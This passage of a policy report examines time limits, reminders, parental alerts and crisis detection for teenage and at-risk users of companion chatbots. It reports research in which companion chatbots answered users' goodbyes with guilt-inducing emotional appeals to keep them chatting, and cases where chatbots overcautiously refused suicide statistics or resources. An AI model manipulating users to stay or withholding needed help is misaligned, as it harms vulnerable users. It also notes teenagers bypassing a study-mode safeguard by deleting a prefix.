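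### Legal caps on gaming

From November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or under with about 102,000 older ones. It subtracted the change in the older group's internet use from the change in the younger group's, which removes any trend that affected both equally.

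By this measure, the ban reduced daily internet use by 3.6 minutes in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013. In 2014 and 2015 the researchers could no longer detect an effect. The ban did not change how long adolescents slept or how many showed signs of internet addiction. Because the surveys measured all internet use, they could have missed children who switched from games to videos at midnight. But those children would be no better rested, and more sleep was one of the ban's main aims. In 2021 the government decided to abolish the ban, and ministries said that it was having no positive effect and had not kept up with changes in gaming, according to Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children*.

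China went much further. From November 2019, it required companies to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. Since September 2021, it has allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed seven billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before and after China's 2019 playtime rules began. The data came from games built with Unity, a common development tool. Play counted as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of the week. In an average week, the share of player profiles with heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours. Other countries saw similar increases without new rules, so the researchers do not think the policy backfired.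 Play did not fall after the stricter 2021 rules either.

This study's biggest weakness is that its data do not include players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in the Unity data, halving minors' play would have reduced the total by only about 3%, and a small increase among adults could have hidden that drop. Zendle and colleagues also followed 10,000 profiles over time and again found no reduction, but they chose profiles that had played in all 22 weeks, which would exclude any child who gave up a game because of the rules.

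The Unity data also come mostly from small developers. Some of them may not have enforced the rules, and children may have moved to their games from those of larger companies. If so, the study would have included the games children moved to but missed the drop in play at the larger companies.

Surveys of Chinese children are more encouraging. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that 93.6% of 2,715 children, whose average age was almost 11, complied with the 2021 rules. Their reported gaming fell from 60 minutes a day to 44. That is still about five hours a week, and the rules allow only three in a week without a public holiday. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may include offline games, which could explain the gap. Some children may also have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules.

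Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, surveyed 459 adolescents in rural China three times over a year. Those who initially scored as addicted to their phones reduced their weekly play from 3.5 hours to 2.6, and the others from 2.7 hours to 2.4. The survey had no comparison group, and its first round took place in September 2021, after the stricter limit had begun, so it cannot show that the rules caused these reductions. Yang and colleagues also list ways around the limit, such as registering with a parent's identity card, getting a relative to pass the face check and buying someone else's account.

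These results may conflict less than they seem to. Younger children may have played less while total play, most of it by adults, barely changed. It is less clear whether the heaviest under-age players, the main targets of the rules, cut back. China's game companies must also register players under their real names, an advantage American chatbot operators lack. If children can evade a limit under that system, they can probably evade one that relies on an age typed into a phone.

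### Does less use mean less harm?

Cutting back on social media seems to help adults a little. Allcott and colleagues paid another random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Among people with the limit-setting tool, wellbeing improved by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

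People who cut back mostly reported better concentration and less distraction. Their happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Two other trials that Allcott led had similar results. Leaving Facebook for four weeks improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and staying off Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks improved it by about 0.05.

Researchers disagree about what effects of this size mean. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 social media experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, objected that very short experiments mostly capture withdrawal and that longer ones tend to find benefits. Their objection is reasonable, but Allcott's trials lasted for weeks and still found small benefits. Allcott and colleagues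 point out that 0.09 standard deviations is roughly 25–40% of the effect of psychological help such as self-help or individual therapy. But participants know they have cut back, and some may report feeling better because they expect to.

Trials on children are rarer. A Danish trial (Schmidt-Persson et al., 2024) of 89 families with 181 children assigned about half of the families to limit leisure screen use to three hours a week per person for two weeks. The children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation compared with the other families, a much larger effect than in the adult trials. But the ratings came from parents, who knew whether their family had cut back. Many of the children were also too young to be typical users of companion chatbots, and whole families cut back on leisure screen use together, which a cap on one app would not achieve.

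The gaming limits offer less reason to expect health benefits. South Korea's ban did not improve sleep. In Yang and colleagues' survey, phone addiction scores fell from 41 to 30 among adolescents who started with high scores, but stayed at about 20 among the rest. People selected for unusually high scores tend to score closer to average the next time, so some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway. Social anxiety in the high-scoring group did not change significantly.

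Results from social media may not carry over to chatbots, partly because the effect of a time limit depends on what people do with the time it frees. In the University of British Columbia trial, students who texted another student became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot did not. A time limit might therefore help a teenager who spends the extra hour with friends but do little for one who spends it alone.

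The time of day when someone uses a chatbot may also matter. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, defines dependence by what the chatbot displaces, such as sleep, schoolwork or seeing people. By that standard, 90 minutes after midnight on a school night may be worse than three hours on a free Saturday, but only the Saturday session would exceed a two-hour limit. A night-time limit would address this more directly, although South Korea's experience suggests it may not help much.

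### Reminders inside a conversation

SB 243's reminder for minors includes a suggestion to take a break and a notice that the chatbot is not human, which could have quite different effects. The suggestion interrupts a habit, while the notice contains information that most users already know and some may find painful.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, criticised reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot in an opinion paper in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that repeated reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. For someone who turns to a chatbot because no one else is available, the notice may be a reminder of that. They think the risk is lower in less emotional conversations. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station,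 also reports a concern that the notices may encourage people to disclose intimate matters, which would not have the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

This is an argument, not a trial result, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on how best to word and deliver the notices. It has some anecdotal support. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by an isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot colder, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite knowing that it was not human. The user then stopped using it altogether, so the change ended the dependence, but painfully.

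A trial would be fairly easy to run. An operator could randomly assign users to see a notice that the chatbot is an AI, a suggestion to take a break, both or neither, then measure how long they keep chatting and how they feel a few weeks later. The trial would need to report results for lonely users separately, since an average could hide harm to them. Until someone runs such a trial, requiring hourly notices in every conversation is hard to justify. A break suggestion that doesn't mention the chatbot's nature is probably less risky, though the gambling and TikTok results suggest that most users will ignore it.

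A chatbot can also undermine a reminder by persuading the user to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model posed as the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then said it was leaving. The chatbots responded to 37% of 1,200 such farewells with an emotional appeal. These appeals included attempts to make the user feel guilty for leaving and hints about something the user would miss.

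The researchers then tested similar replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the extra time may have been short because people usually write very little after saying goodbye. People stayed because they were curious or angry rather than because they were enjoying the conversation. The replies also made them more inclined to stop using the app, which gives operators a commercial reason to avoid such tactics.

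Heavy users may encounter these appeals most often. The researchers also analysed conversations with three chatbots, one of which was among the six apps. Users said goodbye in about 12–23% of these conversations, but the share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people with AI companions described feeling responsible for the companion's emotions. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

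Break reminders should therefore come with a rule against such appeals. If a reminder prompts a teenager to say goodbye and the chatbot answers that it will be lonely without her, the reminder may achieve nothing. Adam's Law covers both problems for minors, since it requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks. A hard cap ends the conversation whatever the chatbot writes, but a user who believes the companion needs her may still leave feeling guilty.

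### What a daily cap would remove

Suppose 100 teenagers use one operator's chatbot. On a typical day, 80 of them chat for 20 minutes, 15 for 90 minutes and five for four hours. Their total use is:

(80 × 20) + (15 × 90) + (5 × 240) = 4,150 minutes

A two-hour cap takes two hours a day from each of the heaviest five, or 600 minutes in total, and nothing from anyone else. The effect depends heavily on where the cap is set:

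| Daily cap | Teenagers affected | Minutes removed | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours | 5 | 300 | 7% |
| Two hours | 5 | 600 | 14% |
| One hour | 20 | 1,350 | 33% |

These figures assume perfect enforcement and that users don't make up lost time elsewhere. If the operator mistakes one of the five heaviest users for an adult, the two-hour cap removes 480 minutes. If the other four then make up half of their lost time on a rival chatbot, total use falls by 240 minutes, or about 6%. They could make up all of it, because the cap applies to each operator separately. A parent who lengthens the permitted hours would reduce the effect further.

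Lowering the cap from two hours to one would more than double the minutes removed, but it would also restrict 15 teenagers who use the chatbot for 90 minutes, perhaps partly for homework. If all 100 teenagers instead cut their use by 16%, as the adults who could set their own limits did, the total would fall by 664 minutes, slightly more than under the two-hour cap. Most of that reduction, however, would come from teenagers who use the chatbot less than two hours a day.

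A two-hour cap makes most sense if very heavy use is itself harmful, which studies of chatbots have not established. If the main danger is what the chatbot writes, the cap does not protect the 95 teenagers who stay under it, and they account for 2,950 of the 4,150 minutes.

In this example, even perfect enforcement would lower average use only from 41.5 minutes a day to 35.5, a change that a small survey could easily miss even though five teenagers would have halved their use. Researchers who study California's limits should therefore report results for the heaviest users separately and measure time on all chatbots, not just one operator's.

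### When the limit arrives during a crisis

A timer runs out regardless of what the user has just written. A 16-year-old might reach her daily limit late at night, shortly after telling a chatbot that she wants to die. If the screen locks, she loses the company she had turned to and perhaps the crisis referral. She might then open another operator's chatbot, which would have no record of the earlier conversation and could take longer to detect the danger.

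Letting a vulnerable user keep talking past a time limit isn't clearly safer than ending the conversation. One of the Raines' complaints is that ChatGPT did not end its conversations with their son. If a chatbot is responding badly, ending the conversation could protect the user. No study appears to have compared the two approaches.

The most sensible design would probably let the crisis protocol override the timer. Ordinary conversation would still end at the limit, but the app would keep a crisis line on the screen and offer to connect the user to a person before closing the chat. It could also leave open a restricted mode that only helps the user reach support. Teenagers would then have little reason to fake a crisis for extra time with a favourite character. A warning ten minutes before the limit would also help by giving users time to say something important or contact a friend.

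This will sometimes fail because it depends on the operator recognising the crisis. Operators could learn how often limits and crises coincide by counting users who reach a limit within, say, ten minutes of a crisis referral. They could also review a sample of other conversations that ended at the limit for missed signs of crisis.

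## Does parental supervision protect teenagers?

Parental supervision may protect some teenagers, but no study seems to have tested this for users of companion chatbots. Most of the tools for teenagers work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager agrees. When outside testers linked parent and teenager accounts and raised suicide with ChatGPT, the parent's account often received no alert. An internal Meta study of social media found no link between parents' monitoring and teenagers' control over their own use, though it could have missed an effect.

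### What parents can do on four chatbots

A parent may be able to approve a child's access, set limits, see summaries or transcripts, or receive alerts. Parents give approval before the first conversation, when they have little to judge by. Limits work even if the parent never learns what the child writes about. Summaries and transcripts show parents harmless conversations as well as dangerous ones, whereas alerts are supposed to reveal only the danger.

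| Power | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Meta AI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve access | Not among the parental settings | Not part of its parental tool | Block on AI characters, announced in 2025 | Required for under-13s |
| Set limits | Quiet hours; switches for some features | Not part of its parental tool | Time limits, scheduled breaks, stricter content setting | Screen-time limits and app blocks through Family Link |
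| See summaries or transcripts | Neither | Weekly email on time spent and top characters | Up to ten topics from the past week | Time spent in each app |
| Receive alerts | Self-harm, disordered eating, bans for violence | Not part of its parental tool | Suicide and self-harm | In development in November 2026 |

A parent and teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if one sends an invitation and the other accepts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the parent can then schedule quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off features such as voice mode and saved memories. Parents cannot read conversations. The settings don't include a daily cap, and memory is on by default in most places, so OpenAI will have to change both for Californian teenagers by July 2027. Teenagers also get a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according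 to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

Character.AI's Parental Insights tool sends parents a weekly email, but only if the teenager invites them, according to ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool*. The email lists the characters the teenager spends the most time with but not what they discuss, and Futurism notes that a character's public persona often gives little idea of the conversations. The tool matters less now that under-18s cannot use open-ended chat. Teenagers who still use it by passing as adults are unlikely to invite a parent.

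Meta shows parents the subjects their teenager has raised with Meta AI. For example, a question about coding a website might appear as "Technology" (Meta, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*). The parent sees the main topic and every subtopic it could include, so a worried parent may suspect the wrong one. The topic appears even if Meta AI declined to answer (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). Meta began extending supervision to its separate Meta AI app in October (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026).

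Google requires a parent to switch Gemini on for a child under 13, and emails the parent when the child first uses it. Its help page advises parents to tell children that Gemini is not something to confide in. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* that in early November parents could not set a time limit for Gemini alone, but Google appeared to be building one.

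One advantage of Google's Family Link app over the chatbot companies' own controls is that it can limit several chatbots at once. Google tells teenagers that a parent who supervises their Google account can block any app, block websites in the Chrome browser and cap total screen time. Quiet hours on ChatGPT don't restrict other chatbots.

### How an alert reaches a parent

An alert has to pass through five steps:

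1. The teenager writes something worrying while logged in to a linked account.
2. Software flags the conversation.
3. A human reviewer decides whether it is serious.
4. The company sends the parent an email, text or app notification.
5. The parent reads it and responds in time.

OpenAI and Meta both use human reviewers for self-harm alerts. If ChatGPT's reviewers find a serious concern, the parent gets a brief description of the type of concern and advice on where to find support. Meta alerts parents even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be false alarms (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, 2026). Its alerts began in July 2026 in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Gemini had no way to report conversations to parents in November (Schenck, *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*,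 2026).

ChatGPT's alerts to parents have performed badly in tests. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products for Common Sense Media, reports that no parent account received an alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

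A second test casts some doubt on the institute's explanation. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, linked four accounts registered to 13-year-olds to parent accounts in October 2026. It waited at least a day, then used each account to ask 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs. The British and Irish parents each received an alert less than 15 minutes after the suicide questions began, so an alert does not always require weeks of history. The American and Canadian parents received no alert during at least five days of checking.

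Neither test shows at which stage the alerts failed. The software may have overlooked the messages, or a reviewer may have read them and decided that a question in a fresh conversation was not a sign of danger. The campaign group's test also used only four accounts, so it can't establish how often alerts fail. But both tests show that parents should not take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. OpenAI warns that its notifications may miss some concerns and are not real-time monitoring.

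Companies could send more alerts, but serious crises are rare enough that many would be false. Suppose a million teenagers have linked parents and 1,000 of them are at serious risk in a given month. The software flags 80% of those at risk and 0.5% of the others. Reviewers then approve 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the mistaken ones:

| Stage | Teenagers at risk | Other teenagers | Share correct |
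|---|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | n/a |
| Software flags the conversation | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Reviewer approves an alert | 720 | 500 | 59% |

In this invented example, human review removes about 4,500 false alarms but also stops 80 alerts that parents needed. If reviewers rejected fewer flags, approving 98% of the correct ones and half of the mistaken ones, the parents of 64 more at-risk teenagers would be alerted, and about 2,000 more families would get a false alarm. Saving a life may justify the extra false alarms, but parents who have already had two may not act quickly on a third alert.

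### How many families use the controls

There is little public data on how many families use parental controls on chatbots. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many teenagers have a linked parent. *Meta expands parental insights into teens' conversations with AI*, a repost of a company announcement from April 2026, claims that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year. Without the starting number, we can't rule out that supervised teenagers are still a small minority.

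Experience with an older Meta product suggests that few parents will use supervision tools for chatbots. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn said the company's own data showed that people using its virtual reality headsets overwhelmingly did not use parental supervision. Sattizahn is a critic of Meta, and headsets are not chatbots, but in both cases a parent has to know the tool exists and set it up.

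Take-up can matter more than the quality of the alerts. If 20% of at-risk teenagers had a linked parent, the system in the example would alert the parents of about 14 in 100. Perfect detection would raise this to 20, while doubling take-up would raise it to 29. Teenagers who get on badly with their parents are probably less likely to link accounts, so the gain from promoting the tool could be smaller.

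Adam's Law tries to get more parents to use parental controls by requiring operators to promote them through reminders and tutorials. Operators must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features by January 2028 and every two years after that, according to the text in GovBuddy. To make its own parental controls easier to use, Google announced an assistant on 1 December that lets parents change settings by asking for what they want (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*).

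Even a parent who sets up every parental control may have less control than they think. A teenager can unlink their ChatGPT account from their parent's at any time, although ChatGPT notifies the parent. According to Consumer Reports, a teenager can also open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in, and the parent would not be notified of either. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could get out of Study Hours, scheduled times when ChatGPT is meant to tutor rather than give answers, by deleting a short prefix from their message.

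### Does supervision change what teenagers do?

The most relevant research is Project MYST, a study by Meta and the University of Chicago that became public through lawsuits against Meta. It followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*, it found no link between parental monitoring, whether reported by parents or teenagers, and how well teenagers regulated their attention to social media. One in three teenagers reported compulsive use.

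Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist and paid expert witness for New Mexico in its lawsuit against Meta, told the jury that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying to get them to stop. She used the finding to rebut the idea that heavy use is the fault of inattentive parents. It does count against that idea, but it is much weaker evidence that supervision fails.

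Suppose some teenagers would spend four hours a day on Instagram if left alone, and others would spend two. Only the heavy users' parents supervise them, which cuts their use by an hour a day. The supervised teenagers now average three hours and the unsupervised ones two. In a survey, supervised teenagers would appear to use Instagram more, even though supervision reduced their use by a quarter. With slightly different numbers, the two groups would show no difference, which is close to what Project MYST reported.

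Supervision can look more effective than it is because parents who set up controls early may also eat with their children, notice when they are upset and keep phones out of bedrooms. Those habits may be why their children do well, and the controls may have contributed nothing.

Project MYST's measures may also be a poor guide to supervising chatbot use. Monitoring can mean asking a teenager about Instagram every evening or using software to lock it at ten o'clock, and the two may have different effects. The study's results on compulsive use also don't show whether an alert helps a parent reach a suicidal child in time.

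A better test would be to invite a random half of parents to link accounts and compare all the teenagers in the two groups, whether or not their parents accepted. If the invitation raised linking from 10% to 40% and improved average wellbeing by 0.03 standard deviations, the effect on the families who linked because of it would be:

0.03 ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.1 standard deviations

This assumes that an invitation has no effect on families who ignore it. A trial of this kind would need thousands of families to detect such a small effect, and far more to learn anything about suicide. A company with millions of teenage users could run one fairly cheaply.

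### Teenagers who have reason to fear an alert

The main objection to supervision is that it may stop teenagers from asking for help. A girl who thinks she has an eating disorder might ask a chatbot about it because she is too ashamed to ask her mother. If she expects her mother to find out, she may ask no one. The risk is greatest for the children who rely on chatbots most, and Common Sense Media's 2026 survey suggests that these children tend to be the unhappiest.

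Some teenagers are in danger from their parents. If a boy's father beats him, an alert about the boy could go to the father. A girl may be suicidal because her parents would throw her out for being gay, and even an alert that reveals only a risk of self-harm will lead them to ask why. ChatGPT allows a teenager to link to only one parent at a time, so if the linked parent is the hostile one, the other gets no alert.

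Nobody appears to have measured whether alerts make teenagers confide less in chatbots or how many alerts reach abusive parents. The objection is still strong enough to affect how companies design alerts, and there are several ways to address it.

A company can alert parents only when a teenager is in imminent danger, the threshold in California's Adam's Law, and so keep most embarrassing questions private. Meta also alerts parents in ambiguous cases, which makes it more likely to expose a teenager who was in no immediate danger. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts because he believes teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if their child may be at risk.

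Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be notified, and to tell them again when it happens. The warning will deter some of them from confiding in the chatbot. But a teenager who learns of the system only when a parent responds to a notification may never again trust a chatbot, or perhaps the parent, with the subject that prompted it.

The law's exception for cases where an alert could put the child at risk of serious harm is harder to apply. The operator knows about a violent father only if the child has mentioned him, possibly in a conversation months earlier. A human reviewer who reads enough of the history might notice, but neither OpenAI's help page nor Meta's announcement describes such a check. The law also has a separate duty to notify a parent after a child has seriously self-harmed, and that duty does not include the exception.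 It applies only where notice is "practicable", and a court would have to decide whether notifying a parent is "practicable" when the home is dangerous.

For these teenagers, a direct connection to a crisis line is probably better than an alert, and California lets operators offer it instead. But the teenager has to accept it. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when someone seems to be at imminent risk, as it already does for posts on Facebook and Instagram.

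Alerts for imminent danger are therefore easier to defend than regular summaries. Weekly lists of topics cover every supervised teenager, most of whom are in no danger, and a parent could easily miss a crisis in them. Full transcripts would be worse for privacy, and none of the four companies' tools appears to offer them. But Adam's Law preserves parents' existing right under California privacy law to request a child's personal information, which might include conversations.

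Conversations hidden from parents can still reach other people. Character.AI told teenagers who turned on Parental Insights that their chats would stay private. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and a bidder has offered $10 million for its users' data, including chat logs. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors.

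### Teenagers with no linked parent

Ambrose prefers parental controls to bans and universal limits because families differ in what they want and what their children need. This is a good argument when a parent takes part. But many teenagers will have no parent linked to their account, because their parents are busy, uninterested or unaware of the tool, or because the teenagers don't want them involved.

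Adam's Law keeps its strict defaults and crisis referrals for these teenagers, but no parent receives an alert. On ChatGPT today, teenagers can escape quiet hours by unlinking their account from a parent's. Under Adam's Law, unlinking should bring back the one-hour and two-hour limits, so it would appeal mainly to teenagers whose parents had set stricter limits.

The drawback is that a 17-year-old with an unhelpful parent has no honest way to get more time. The law recognises only a parent or legal guardian, so a grandmother raising him without legal guardianship cannot lift the limit either. He could open an account as an adult, or ask an older friend to pose as his parent, since OpenAI's listed steps for linking accounts do not include proof of the relationship.

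A teenager who gave a false age would avoid the time limit, but he would also lose the teenage content restrictions, and his parents could not receive alerts about him. OpenAI's age prediction is supposed to catch such users, but it missed the institute's test accounts. If a strict default leads some teenagers to lie and the operator believes them, they could end up less protected than they would be under a mild one.

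As a compromise, operators could give 16- and 17-year-olds without a linked parent a longer daily limit while keeping the rules on romance and crisis referrals. These teenagers would have less reason to lie about their age, though the heaviest users among those who gave their real age would also get more time. Operators could find out how strong the temptation to lie is by counting how many teenagers open an adult account on the same device soon after they first reach the limit.

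## How can at-risk adults be protected when age does not identify them?

Operators can show a crisis line to any adult who might be suicidal, because a mistaken notice does very little harm. They can't justify locking out or reporting everyone they suspect, since even a good detector would flag far more people who are safe than people in danger. Stronger measures are easier to justify when adults choose them in advance, for example by naming a friend whom the operator may alert. But no one seems to have published evidence that such measures help chatbot users.

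### Why risk is harder to detect than age

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had spent months confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, while her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. An age check would have correctly identified her as an adult without protecting her. Only her conversations with ChatGPT showed how much danger she was in.

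Unlike age, suicidal risk can rise and fall within one conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. A flag from last week may therefore be out of date, and a calm message today is weak evidence that a user is safe. The best predictors are past suicide attempts and self-harm, but an operator usually knows nothing about a user's history of either. Even clinicians predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

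Chatbots seem to recognise open statements of intent fairly well but hints much less well. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Mpathic, a company that tests chatbots in long conversations with trained psychologists, found that almost all struggled with subtler signs. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic to help fix such problems, so it has some incentive to find them.

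OpenAI has tried to connect warning signs that appear in a user's separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and consults them only when there is a serious concern. In the company's own tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain mistakes. A mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats an adult in later chats.

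### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI published the main figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
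|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched ChatGPT traffic for matches. It warned that small changes in method could change the results considerably. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The rows also include teenagers, with no separate figures for adults.

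The counts may be too high because the detection system wrongly flags some users. Suppose 0.05% of users were planning suicide, and the system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would report 0.15%, three times the true figure. The counts could also be too low because they leave out people who hint at suicide or never mention it. OpenAI acknowledges accepting some false alarms to find more real cases, but it hasn't published how many of each there are.

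Measuring how many users who are planning suicide the software misses would take a lot of work. If clinicians read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen users, they could expect to find only about 15 such users, too few to make an estimate.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released newer rates. In August 2026 NPR applied the 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million a week. The same rate would give 1.5 million for the billion weekly users OpenAI claimed in September, but the rate may be different now, since both ChatGPT and its users have changed.

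These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has guessed that as many as 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week may have talked to ChatGPT about it first (ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*). If both his guess and OpenAI's estimate were right, about one in 800 of the people OpenAI counts each week as showing suicidal intent would go on to die by suicide. So even with a detector that never misread a conversation, an operator could not know whose life was in danger.

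### What an imperfect detector would do

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of the other 798.8 million. These accuracy rates are invented. Each week it would flag:

1,200,000 × 0.90 = 1,080,000 users at risk

798,800,000 × 0.01 = 7,988,000 other users

Only 12% of the flags would be right. For psychosis and mania, which are about half as common, the same detector would be right 6% of the time. A more selective detector would be right more often but could miss more people:

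| Detector | At-risk users flagged | At-risk users missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,080,000 | 120,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,080,000 | 120,000 | 799,000 | 57% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 600,000 | 600,000 | 80,000 | 88% |

Whether eight million false flags a week are acceptable depends on what ChatGPT does after flagging someone. If it shows a helpline number, eight million people scroll past a message they don't need. If it locks the account, eight million people, including novelists, nurses and people worried about a friend, lose a tool that many of them use for work. If it calls the police, officers arrive at the homes of people who were never in danger. Even with the most selective detector in the table, officers would go to 80,000 wrong addresses a week, which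 would be hard to defend.

An operator can use the mildest response freely, as Anthropic does with its chatbot Claude. The company's *Protecting well being of users* describes a small AI model that scans conversations and triggers a banner with sources of human support. The banner is also meant to appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide or, according to a protocol Anthropic has published, asking how to help another person. Most of these users are probably in no danger, but some people present their own thoughts as a story or a friend's problem, and the banner does not stop anyone from continuing the conversation.

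A false alarm does more harm when it changes the answer. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND study in which Gemini would not give the number of Americans who die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT would not directly name good online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. The second refusal could have hurt the people the caution was meant to protect. An operator should therefore add the helpline to a harmless answer instead of replacing the answer with it.

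### Crisis referrals and break prompts

Some evidence suggests that helplines help people who call them. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould et al., 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis centres and found that they were less suicidal by the end of the call. Among the 380 whom the researchers reached again, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall over the following weeks. The study had no comparison group, and people often call at their worst moment, so some would have improved anyway.

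It's much less clear how many people call a helpline because a chatbot suggests it. ChatGPT recommended the 988 line to Sophie Rottenberg, but NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear a call could lead to forced hospitalisation. Showing them the number more often may not help, but an honest explanation of what happens on a call might.

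How an operator makes the referral probably matters too. In a "warm handoff", a clinician puts the patient directly in touch with the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot could come closer to this by offering to start the call and staying in the conversation until someone answers. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, recommended something similar in Psychiatric Times (2025) and argued that chatbots should push harder towards human contact as a user's distress rises.

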